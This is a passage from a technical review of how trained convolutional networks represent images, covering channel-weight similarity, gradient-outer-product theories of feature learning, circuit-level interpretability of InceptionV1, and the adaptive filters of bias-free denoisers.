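where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the singular values. For the two networks at the start of this section, with their filters in the same order, the result is 0. They then rescale the measure so that 0 means no more similar than a randomly rotated copy, and 1 means as similar as a covariance is to a fresh estimate of itself from the same number of units.

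Two networks trained on the small ImageNet images from different random starts had very similar channel eigenvectors. Guth and Ménard treat this as the highest similarity one can expect. They then compared networks trained on different subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no overlap. The leading channel eigenvectors were still similar over a range of layers, though the similarity faded gradually towards the classifier. Networks trained on more varied datasets used more directions. The shared eigenvectors would explain why the early layers of one network often work well in another. All the comparisons used one family of architectures and 32×32 images, so they provide little evidence about networks of other designs.

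### Random labels

Assigning the images random labels changes the task more drastically, because the network can then learn only by memorising each image's label. When Guth and Ménard did this on ImageNet, the same spatial eigenvectors appeared, slightly distorted. Photographs and the architecture are apparently enough to produce them, whether or not the labels make sense.

The channel-weight covariances of a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2. But two networks trained on different sets of random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer, so their weights were not simply random. Networks that memorise labels seem to combine channels in a characteristic way.

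These two results come from different experiments. The spatial test used 224×224 images without shifts or flips. The channel test used 32×32 images with shifts and flips, and its spatial filters were frozen, so they could not have changed with the labels. An experiment that measured both in one network would support the contrast more strongly.

The evidence suggests that a network stores information about its task mainly in its channel weights. For ordinary tasks, this applies mostly to the later layers, because the early channel weights are similar even between networks trained on different datasets. The last layers therefore reveal the most about how one classifier differs from another, but alignment also works least well there.

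No fixed description like a wavelet formula is known for these weights. A wavelet weights each position by its distance and direction from the centre, but the channels of a trained network come in no particular order and have no distances between them. They would have an order if, as Mallat proposed, groups of channels follow transformations such as rotation. Guth and Ménard do not try to interpret the channel eigenvectors individually, so the similarity of these eigenvectors across networks neither confirms nor contradicts Mallat's proposal.

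### Sensitivity as an explanation

Another line of work tries to predict the covariances from what the trained network's output is sensitive to. It began with fully connected networks, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended it to images. They write all the weights of a unit, across positions and channels, as one row of a matrix $W$, and propose that after training

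$$W^{T}W\;\propto\;\sum_{p}\sum_{(i,j)} g_{p,ij}\,g_{p,ij}^{T}.$$

Here $g_{p,ij}$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the patch at position $(i,j)$ of the layer's input for image $p$. It measures how much the output would change with a small change to each number in the patch. The right-hand side, divided by the number of terms, is called the average gradient outer product. Under this proposal, a layer gives large weights to the patterns that most affect the output.

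The first network in the opening example breaks this rule. Its output depends only on the horizontal-edge filter, so only that filter's pattern appears on the right-hand side, while $W^TW$ contains both filters equally. The rule is therefore a claim about trained networks. For it to hold here, training would have to shrink the unused filter.

Beaglehole and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sides was usually above 0.9 in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models trained on ImageNet, including in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13. The chain rule accounts for some of the resemblance. Each gradient is $W^T$ times the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, so the right-hand side always has the form $W^TKW$ for some matrix $K$. But the correlations were lower before training, and the chain rule alone cannot explain that difference.

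Beaglehole and colleagues also prove the rule for one step of gradient descent, starting from weights of zero and under some conditions on the rest of the network. The proof covers very little of real training. After that step, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern, so both sides of the rule can only be multiples of that pattern's outer product with itself.

Their experiments with kernel machines are more persuasive. A kernel machine predicts an image's label from its similarity to the training images, and normally it learns no features. Beaglehole and colleagues fitted one, computed its average gradient outer product over patches, reweighted the patches with the result, and repeated the process. On photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors came to resemble edge detectors. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.0%, and to 87.3% with several such layers stacked. A small convolutional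 network reached 84.5%. The method gained only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the gradient outer product is the mathematical origin of edge detectors. It does produce them without a neural network, but why the output should be most sensitive to edges remains unexplained.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give a simple case in which the rule fails. A network with two rectifier units computes $\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. The two sides of the rule are then

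$$W^{T}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries appear because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time. No power of the second matrix is proportional to the first, yet the Pearson correlation between their entries is exactly 1 because it ignores an added constant. High correlations like those in AlexNet and VGG can therefore occur even when the rule is not strictly true.

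Tansley and colleagues also prove that in a network of $L$ layers without rectifiers, under suitable training conditions, $W^TW$ for the first layer equals the gradient outer product raised to the power $1/L$. The right exponent thus depends on depth, at least in linear networks, whereas the rule for convolutional networks has no exponent. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) treats the match as approximate and says its quality depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), which applies the rule to arithmetic with corrupted data, still describes it as empirically validated.

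Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the rule with one they can prove. Many training methods include weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero with a strength $\lambda$. When training has settled, this pull exactly balances the pull of the training error, which leads to

$$W^{T}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h(x_i)^{T},$$

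where $h(x_i)$ is the layer's input for image $i$, and $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the gradient of the error on that image with respect to this input. In fully connected networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the weights better than the gradient outer product did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed artificial cases in which the older rule's prediction is almost uncorrelated with the weights, while theirs still holds.

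The theorem requires weight decay, so it cannot explain the channel covariances that Guth and Ménard found in networks they trained without weight decay. Both formulas also contain gradients of the trained network, so one has to train the network before calculating either.

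## What do interpretability methods find that single units respond to?

Units in the early layers of a trained network mostly respond to patterns that people can name, such as edges, lines and curves. Many of these units respond to the same pattern at different orientations, as the filters in a wavelet bank do. Deeper units respond to parts of objects or whole objects, and some respond to several unrelated things.

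Most of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet. Researchers in the Circuits project studied its individual units and published their findings in 2020 and 2021. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the project understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) believe that the typical unit, or at least some combination of units, is understandable. *ESSI* (2026), which studies a more recent vision model, calls such cases the exception. Olah's estimates support the optimistic view much better for the early layers than for the rest of the network.

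### Finding what excites a unit

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and pick out those that produce the unit's largest outputs, or activations. These photographs can be misleading. For example, many of the ones that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve units show clocks, so anyone who looked only at them might call it a clock detector. Looking at weaker responses as well helps, so Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, samples images at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the largest activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images with the largest activations explain a feature well only if the feature responds to something in one place in the image.

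Photographs also can't separate things that always occur together. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads might respond only to the snout, or to the kind of fur found on heads. Feature visualisation addresses this by building an image from scratch. Starting from random noise, a computer calculates how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The aim is to find

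$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big[a_k(x)-R(x)\big],$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ for image $x$ and $R$ is a penalty, or regulariser, on unnatural-looking images. Without it, the result is often a fine, noisy pattern that excites the unit but shows nothing recognisable. One common penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. Another technique shifts, rotates and rescales the image a little at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

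In the first layer, feature visualisation shows nothing that the filter weights don't already show. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, and among all patches with the same energy, the one that maximises this sum is a copy of the filter. In deeper layers, the method produces a comparable image of what a unit responds to, which the weights alone would not provide.

Each run of the optimisation produces only one extreme image, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, optimise several images together and reward differences between them. For the dog's head unit, the image contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, so the unit responds to more than a snout. Olah and his co-workers on the Circuits project regard this as causal evidence, because the optimisation starts from noise and makes every change to raise the unit's activation.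 But the regulariser also shapes the image, and an artificial image that strongly excites a unit may not resemble what excites it in photographs.

Researchers can also draw test images that vary one property at a time, such as the orientation of a line. Plotting a unit's activation against that property gives a tuning curve. Neuroscientists have long used the same method on cells in the visual cortex. It gives precise measurements, but only for the properties researchers thought to vary.

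### Scoring units against labels

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates the naming of units. It uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, it sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marks the region of each image where the unit exceeds it. The score for unit $k$ and label $c$ is

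$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region the unit marks in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region with the label, and the vertical bars count pixels. If the unit marks 100 pixels, the label covers 60 and they share 30, the score is 30/130, or 0.23. The usual cut-off for calling a unit a detector is 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks the wheels of every car and nothing else, and wheels take up 10% of each car. Its score for "car" is 0.10. If the collection has no label for wheels, the method will label the unit a car detector. The Circuits researchers found a similar case in InceptionV1, where the best label for one early unit was "cat", although the unit appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

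### Reading a circuit

The remaining method uses the weights between neighbouring layers. If we know what the units in two such layers respond to, the weights show how the network builds the later layer's features from the earlier layer's. A circuit is a small group of units and the weights that connect them.

In many of InceptionV1's layers, a 1×1 step first reduces the channels to a smaller number, and a 3×3 or 5×5 step follows. To get a single grid of weights from input unit $a$ to output unit $b$, Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps together:

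$$W_{a\to b}(u)=\sum_m W^{(2)}_{m\to b}(u)\,W^{(1)}_{a\to m},$$

where $u$ is a position in the grid and $m$ runs over the channels in between. This ignores the rectifier between the two steps, so the result is an approximation. A positive weight at the top left of the grid means that $b$ becomes more active when $a$ is active up and to the left. Whether this happens in a particular photograph depends on the activations as well as the weights.

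### From edges to objects

The Circuits researchers examined the units with all of these methods except Network Dissection's automatic labels, and sorted the early ones into families by hand. They regard some of the families as real and others as categories of convenience. Going from the input towards the classifier, they describe roughly the following sequence:

| Layer | Typical units |
|---|---|
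| conv2d0 | Gabor-like stripes, contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | Edges at any exact position, with either side bright |
| conv2d2 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | Early curves, small circles, borders between fine and coarse texture |
| mixed3b | Curves, object boundaries, parted fur, very small heads |
| mixed4a | Spirals, complex shapes, three-dimensional forms |
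| mixed4b to mixed4e | Dogs' heads, cars and other objects |

The order is only approximate. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes mixed3a and mixed3b mainly as layers of textures, and their curves and boundaries became apparent only after closer study. Even in mixed4a, it can be hard to tell whether a unit responds to a shape or an object. One unit that looked like a detector of upward-facing curves turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans photographed at an angle.

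The second layer comes closest to a scattering transform. Its edge units add up several Gabor-like outputs from the first layer, including pairs with opposite signs. If $a$ is the output of a Gabor filter and $b$ is the output of a copy shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, the rectified values of $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$ add up to $|a|+|b|$. As a pattern of stripes slides past, this sum varies between 1 and 1.41 times the strength of the pattern, while the modulus in a scattering transform, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, stays exactly equal to that strength. A trained network can therefore approximate the wavelet modulus with rectifiers, although its first-layer filters are messier than designed ones.

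### Curve detectors

Ten units in mixed3b respond to curved lines and borders with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied these units in detail because artificial curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate the units from the pixels. Every feature visualisation of the units showed curves, even when the optimisation rewarded variety.

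To find out what one unit responds to in photographs, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches into four groups without seeing the activations: curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45° away from the expected orientation, and patches with no curve. The patches with the highest activations were mostly curves in the expected orientation. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases had no visible curve. When patches were weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

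Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. To check, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to the curve unit, and made a feature visualisation of the result. It showed faint curves in many of the patches that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This is suggestive, but the previous layer also contains curve units, and if one were active by mistake, the visualisation would show a curve that isn't in the photograph.

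The tuning tests are more convincing. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve unit, its activation fell off in a bell shape and the next unit's activation rose. Drawings of simple curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units respond to curves with a wide range of radii. They also respond somewhat to straight edges, but only within a narrow range of orientations.

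Tests with angles helped to show that the unit responds to more than orientation. An angle excited the unit when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and more so when both sides did. The response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The unit thus measures how closely a shape follows an arc, and an edge or an angle can match part of one.

Two results make these units look less like something an engineer would design. They respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and there are several explanations for this but no clear favourite. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve can also change their activation by several standard deviations.

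### How the network builds them

The weights between layers show how later curve units are built from earlier ones. In the 5×5 grid of weights connecting a curve unit in mixed3a to one in mixed3b with the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc. The mixed3b unit therefore becomes active when the mixed3a unit is active at several points along that arc, each time for a short piece of curve that touches it. Mixed3a units for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

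These negative weights probably also explain why the later curve units do not respond to curves turned by 180°, while the early ones respond to them weakly.

To test this account, the researchers tried to build curve detectors without training. According to Olah's slides, they wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers. Gabor filters in the lowest layer combine to detect short lines, and detectors for lines and small curves combine to detect larger curves. The program calculates each unit's weights from its orientation. It set about 50,000 weights, most of them rotated copies of a few patterns. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the hand-built and learned detectors on drawn curves and found that they responded much like each other across a range of radii and orientations.

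This is unusually strong evidence, because a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to produce working detectors. The trained network may also do other things, however. The artificial units handle colour and texture less well than the trained ones, and Olah and colleagues say the trained circuit has many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

A person can write down the weights of a curve detector in advance, much as Mallat's scattering transform uses fixed wavelet filters. But a curve detector adds together channels with different orientations at different positions. An ordinary scattering transform keeps its channels separate, so it has no unit of this kind.

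### Rotated copies and filter banks

A designed filter bank with ten orientations would space them evenly around the circle, 36° apart, but the curve units in mixed3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found families of units throughout the early layers that detect transformed copies of the same feature, including rotated lines, edges and boundaries. Copies of different sizes are usually in different layers. The weights that combine small curves into a small circle are arranged much like those that combine large curves into a large circle in a later layer. A wavelet cascade produces its larger wavelets in a similar way.

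The weights between two families also follow a pattern. In four curve units spaced 90° apart, each has positive weights from the early unit with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. The grid of weights rotates with the orientation. This fits Mallat's proposal that a network treats orientation as an extra coordinate and repeats its weights along it. However, the researchers chose these four units because they made the pattern easy to see. The example shows that trained weights can have this structure, but not how common it is.

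Deeper in the network, fewer units are rotated copies of each other and more are mirror images. Photographers usually hold the camera upright, so training photos show dogs facing left and right but few upside down. Some pairs of units differ in other ways, such as one responding to dogs with long snouts and the other to dogs with short snouts. Mallat's proposal allows for changes of this kind in deep layers, whereas the filters in a standard wavelet bank differ only in position, scale and orientation.

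The researchers also built a network in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and trained it on ImageNet. It learned detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur, as InceptionV1 did. The design imposed the rotations, so they are not evidence of what a network learns by itself, but the network could have learned other features to rotate. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether such a design works better.

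### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other. Nobody on the project had expected them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives the example of the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background. Watermark text can also activate them.

The researchers drew images with a different frequency on each side, then varied the orientation of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. The weights from the previous layers fell into two groups, one from units that responded to fine patterns and the other from units that responded to coarse ones, largely regardless of direction. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of weights with a few shared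 patterns, found the same two groups for all the detectors.

If $h$ is the response to fine patterns at each position and $l$ the response to coarse ones, a high-low detector computes approximately

$$\max\big(0,\;h\star o-l\star o\big),$$

where $o$ is a small filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Compare this with a second-order scattering path, $\big||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|$. The first wavelet and its modulus measure the strength of fine detail at each position, just as $h$ does. The second, coarser wavelet measures how that strength varies across the image, which is the job of $o$.

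Unlike a scattering transform, the learned version subtracts the response to coarse patterns, which requires two frequency bands at once, and mixes directions that the transform keeps separate. It also preserves which side has the finer texture, which the transform's second modulus discards. The next layer often discards this information too, because it gives similar weights to two detectors that face opposite ways. Of the 20 units in that layer with the largest total weights from high-low detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

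AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet contain similar units, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet, the ResNet and another Inception model, the weights again divide into a fine and a coarse group. The detectors are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of InceptionV1, though the researchers chose these examples by searching for them.

### Parts and objects

A unit in mixed4c responds to cars and has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its grid and wheel detectors at the bottom. Scattering outputs can record that an image contains circles of a certain size and straight edges of a certain length. No scattering output combines a circle below with an edge above, because each path follows a single channel.

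In InceptionV1, the circuit for dogs' heads extends over four layers. For three of them, the network has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and the units for each direction have negative weights to those for the other. Then a unit with positive weights from both groups responds to a head facing either way. The positions of the parts also matter. Units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side, whereas a simpler network could respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts.

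One way to test an account of what a unit detects is to edit the network. Olah reports that when the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. A change in classification is better evidence than a recognisable picture because it shows that the unit affects the output.

### Units with several meanings

One unit in mixed4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces separate images of whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit is not responding to a subtle property they share. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Polysemantic units make circuits hard to interpret, because a weight between two units that each respond to five features could link any of 25 pairs of features.

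In the car circuit, Olah and colleagues found a clue to why some units respond to unrelated things. The car unit in layer mixed4c responds only to cars, but in the next layer the response to cars is spread over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a layer represent more things than it has units.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose unit $a$ is active for poodles, unit $b$ for terriers, and both are active for cars. The next layer can still recover all three:

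$$\text{poodle}=\max(a-b,0),\qquad \text{terrier}=\max(b-a,0),\qquad \text{car}=\max(a+b-1,0).$$

With activations of 0 or 1, a poodle produces only the first output and a car only the third. The method fails when a poodle and a terrier appear at the same position, because the next layer then produces the output for a car. If this almost never happens, the network loses little accuracy by sharing the units. Anyone examining unit $a$ on its own would find that it responds to both poodles and cars.

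### Separating the meanings

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It takes the vector $x$ of all the channel values at one position and approximates it as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$f(x)=\max\big(0,\,W_e(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and there are usually several times as many features as channels. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets it out, training minimises the average of

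$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

This is close to Olshausen and Field's objective, with channel values in place of image pixels. The main difference is that they solved a separate problem for every patch, while an autoencoder calculates all the strengths $f_i$ in one step. In the example with dogs and cars, the vector for a car is (1, 1). Building it from the poodle and terrier directions takes a total strength of 2, but a separate car direction of length 1 takes only 1.41, so the penalty favours a feature for cars.

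Gorton applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1 in 2024. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as channels, and Gorton trained each one on 5 billion activation vectors. In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton used only the channels from one filter size.

The autoencoder split one second-layer unit, which researchers had been unable to classify, into features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts and edges. It split another unit, which the Circuits researchers had listed as a boundary detector, into a general boundary feature and one for boundaries with fur on one side. In mixed3b, some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations between those of the known units.

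The unit for two different curves split less cleanly, mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised $\lambda$, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, so the third was probably a failure of the autoencoder. The change also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the study a very early report and believes its examples are representative, but did not try to show this systematically.

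Since then, researchers have changed how autoencoders enforce sparsity. *ESSI* lists variants including Top K, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses this kind of autoencoder on the same network and reports examples of features spread over more than one layer. It also suggests using automated methods to understand the network as a whole. Autoencoders have also found features for textures and parts of objects in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

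Later work still finds the curve features but interprets them differently. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined InceptionV1 with a method that can assign several directions to one feature. An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, so it has to split a continuous range of orientations into separate features. The newer method found one feature, a block of directions, that stayed active for curves at every orientation. The mixture of directions within the block depends on the curve's orientation.

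A simple version of such a block has two directions, with strengths $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ for a curve at angle $\theta$. The directional derivatives of a Gaussian work the same way. The block in InceptionV1 also contains terms that vary faster with $\theta$, which let it distinguish nearby orientations more sharply.

On this account, the units and Gorton's features divide the same circle of orientations in different ways. The layer may therefore still have had information about the orientations in the gaps between the ten curve units. An autoencoder with more features could presumably divide the circle more finely, so the number of curve detectors found depends partly on the autoencoder.

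## Does a trained network treat every image with the same filters?

A trained network uses the same weights for every image, but the overall filter it applies changes from image to image. This happens because each rectifier passes some values and sets others to zero, depending on the image. The effect is easiest to see in a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, since its output is also an image and one can trace each output pixel back to the input pixels.

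Consider an image of two pixels, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a network with three rectifier units:

$$u_1=\max\!\Big(0,\tfrac{y_1+y_2}{2}\Big),\quad u_2=\max\!\Big(0,\tfrac{y_1-3y_2}{4}\Big),\quad u_3=\max\!\Big(0,\tfrac{y_2-3y_1}{4}\Big).$$

The two output pixels are $u_1+u_2-u_3$ and $u_1-u_2+u_3$. For the image (5, 3) only $u_1$ is active, and the output is (4, 4). For (9, 1) the second unit is active too, and the output is (6.5, 3.5). Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to multiplication by a matrix:

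$$A(5,3)=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(9,1)=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac34&-\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac54\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in output pixel $i$ per small change in input pixel $j$. Because the network adds no constants (biases), the Jacobian $A(y)$ times the image $y$ gives the entire output, $f(y)=A(y)\,y$. Row $i$ is then the filter that produces output pixel $i$ for that image. With biases, the output has an extra term $b(y)$, so $f(y)=A(y)\,y+b(y)$.

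### Thresholding in a fixed basis

Wavelet denoising also adapts to the image, but in a more limited way. The simplest wavelet basis is the Haar basis, which for two pixels consists of the vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The first vector's coefficient measures the sum of the pixels, and the second's measures their difference. Noise affects both coefficients equally, while photographs have many small difference coefficients and a few large ones. The method therefore sets the difference coefficient to zero if its magnitude is below a threshold, here 1.5.

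The image (5, 3) has a difference coefficient of $2/\sqrt2=1.41$, which the method removes, giving (4, 4). The image (9, 1) has a difference coefficient of 5.66, which the method keeps, leaving the image unchanged. Which coefficients the method keeps depends on the image, but the two basis vectors are always the same.

The threshold also suits only one level of noise. Doubling (5, 3) to (10, 6) raises the difference coefficient to 2.83, above the threshold, so the image passes through unchanged. The three-unit network returns (8, 8), twice its earlier output. In every rectifier network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

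### The filters inside a denoiser

In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) removed the biases from four denoising architectures. One was DnCNN, a stack of 20 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters. They trained both versions of it on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The bias-free version still worked well at a standard deviation of 90, where the ordinary version failed. In the ordinary networks, the term $b(y)$ was small at the noise levels used in training and grew rapidly beyond them, so within the training range the Jacobian accounts for most of their output too.

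Each row of the Jacobian was a local average whose shape depended on the image. In a uniform area, the row's weights spread widely, and near an edge they stayed on one side of it. More noise made the averages wider. They can cover far more than 3×3 pixels, so inspecting the network's own weights would not reveal their shapes.

*The Neural Echo* (2026) describes DnCNN in similar terms and also looks at the columns, which show where one input pixel's contribution ends up. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) applies the approach to a transformer, SwinIR, with a wrapper that makes $f(y)=A(y)\,y$ exact. When SwinIR was trained at a noise level of 25 and run at 5, the plain version had diffuse filters and blurred the image too much, while the wrapped version had filters aligned with the edges.

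Mohan and colleagues then computed the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian, which splits it into input patterns, output patterns and the strength of the connection between them. Most strengths were close to zero, so the network discards most of what the noisy image contains. They defined the effective number of patterns the network keeps as the sum of the squared strengths. For patches of 1,600 pixels, this number fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The patterns it kept contained nearly all of the clean image.

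If a denoiser always kept the same $d$ patterns, the noise left in the output would have energy $d\sigma^2$. In the network, $d$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so the error is proportional to $\sigma$. Wavelet thresholding also keeps more coefficients when there is less noise, but the network differs in the patterns it keeps, which show features of the particular image.

### Bases that follow contours

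Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, studied these patterns through the eigenvectors of the Jacobian, the patterns that it rescales without otherwise changing. If the eigenvectors $e_k$ are orthogonal, the output is

$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\langle y,e_k(y)\rangle\,e_k(y).$$

Wavelet thresholding has the same form, but its factors $\lambda_k$ are 0 or 1 and its vectors $e_k$ are the same for every image $y$. The network's factors and vectors both depend on the image.

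The formula has a theoretical justification. For the denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error, the Jacobian equals

$$\nabla f^\star(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x\,|\,y],$$

the covariance of the clean images $x$ that could have produced the noisy image $y$, divided by the noise variance. A factor near 0 marks a direction in which those clean images hardly differ, so any variation along it in $y$ must be noise.

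A covariance matrix is symmetric and so always has orthogonal eigenvectors, but a trained network's Jacobian need not be symmetric. In the three-unit example, $A(9,1)$ has only one eigenvector, along (1, −1), so the formula does not apply. Kadkhodaie and colleagues assume symmetry because Mohan and colleagues had found that it holds approximately.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, on 100,000 photographs of faces. For a noisy face, the leading eigenvectors were wave patterns. Some ran along the contours of the face and others filled its smooth areas, and the waves became finer as $\lambda_k$ decreased. The researchers call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Its waves bend with the contour, unlike the straight stripes of a Morlet wavelet, whose orientation comes from a fixed list. This kind of basis has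 no formal definition, so researchers have to judge by eye whether a set of eigenvectors qualifies.

### Comparison with the best possible basis

One way to judge a basis is by how well a denoiser would do in it if it knew the clean image when choosing the factor that multiplies each noisy coefficient. For a clean coefficient $c$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best factor is $c^2/(c^2+\sigma^2)$. When $\sigma$ is 1.41, this is 0.5 for a coefficient of 1.41 and 0.94 for one of 5.66. The resulting error is within a factor of two of the smaller of $c^2$ and $\sigma^2$, so a basis works well if it represents the image with a few large coefficients and many tiny ones.

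If the squared coefficients, sorted by size, fall off as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the total error is proportional to $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. At $\alpha=1$ the error is proportional to $\sigma$, the rate Mohan and colleagues found on photographs. At $\alpha=4$ it is proportional to $\sigma^{1.6}$, so it shrinks faster as the noise decreases.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this on artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, where $\alpha$ sets the degree of smoothness. Mathematicians already knew that a basis of bandlets, which oscillate slowly along a contour and change sharply across it, achieves the optimal rate for such images. Networks trained on 100,000 of these images came close to that rate for several values of $\alpha$, and their eigenvectors resembled bandlets but had more flexible shapes. The comparison covers only the rate, so a network whose error was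 always twice the minimum would also achieve the optimal rate.

They also chose image classes for which such a basis is a poor choice:

| Training images | Best basis for small noise | Eigenvectors of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Disks of varying position, size and brightness | 5 vectors | Close to those 5, plus waves along the edge and in the background |
| One face at varying brightness | The face itself | The face, plus wave patterns |
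| Sine waves of varying phase and strength | 2 sine waves | Extra wave patterns |
| Faces with their pixels shuffled, always in the same way | The basis for faces, shuffled | Noisier and less well aligned with the face |

In the first three cases, the extra waves only let noise through and aren't needed to represent the training images. This is good evidence that the network has a built-in bias toward such patterns. Convolution probably contributes to this bias, since pure waves are its eigenfunctions, but it cannot explain why the waves bend. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suspect that the rectifiers cause the bending.

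The results for shuffled faces are harder to interpret. The network denoised these faces much worse than ordinary ones, although a perfect denoiser would do equally well on both, presumably because its small filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related. Yet when the researchers undid the shuffling in the eigenvectors, they also found waves adapted to the face. The convolutions did not use the pixels' original positions, so these waves must come from the statistics of the faces.

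Papers on image diffusion models also differ on whether they emphasize the data or the architecture. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) starts from two properties of convolution, small filters and the same weights at every position. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* argues that denoisers rely on nearby pixels because nearby pixels are correlated in the data, and shows that the best linear denoiser relies on them in much the same way.

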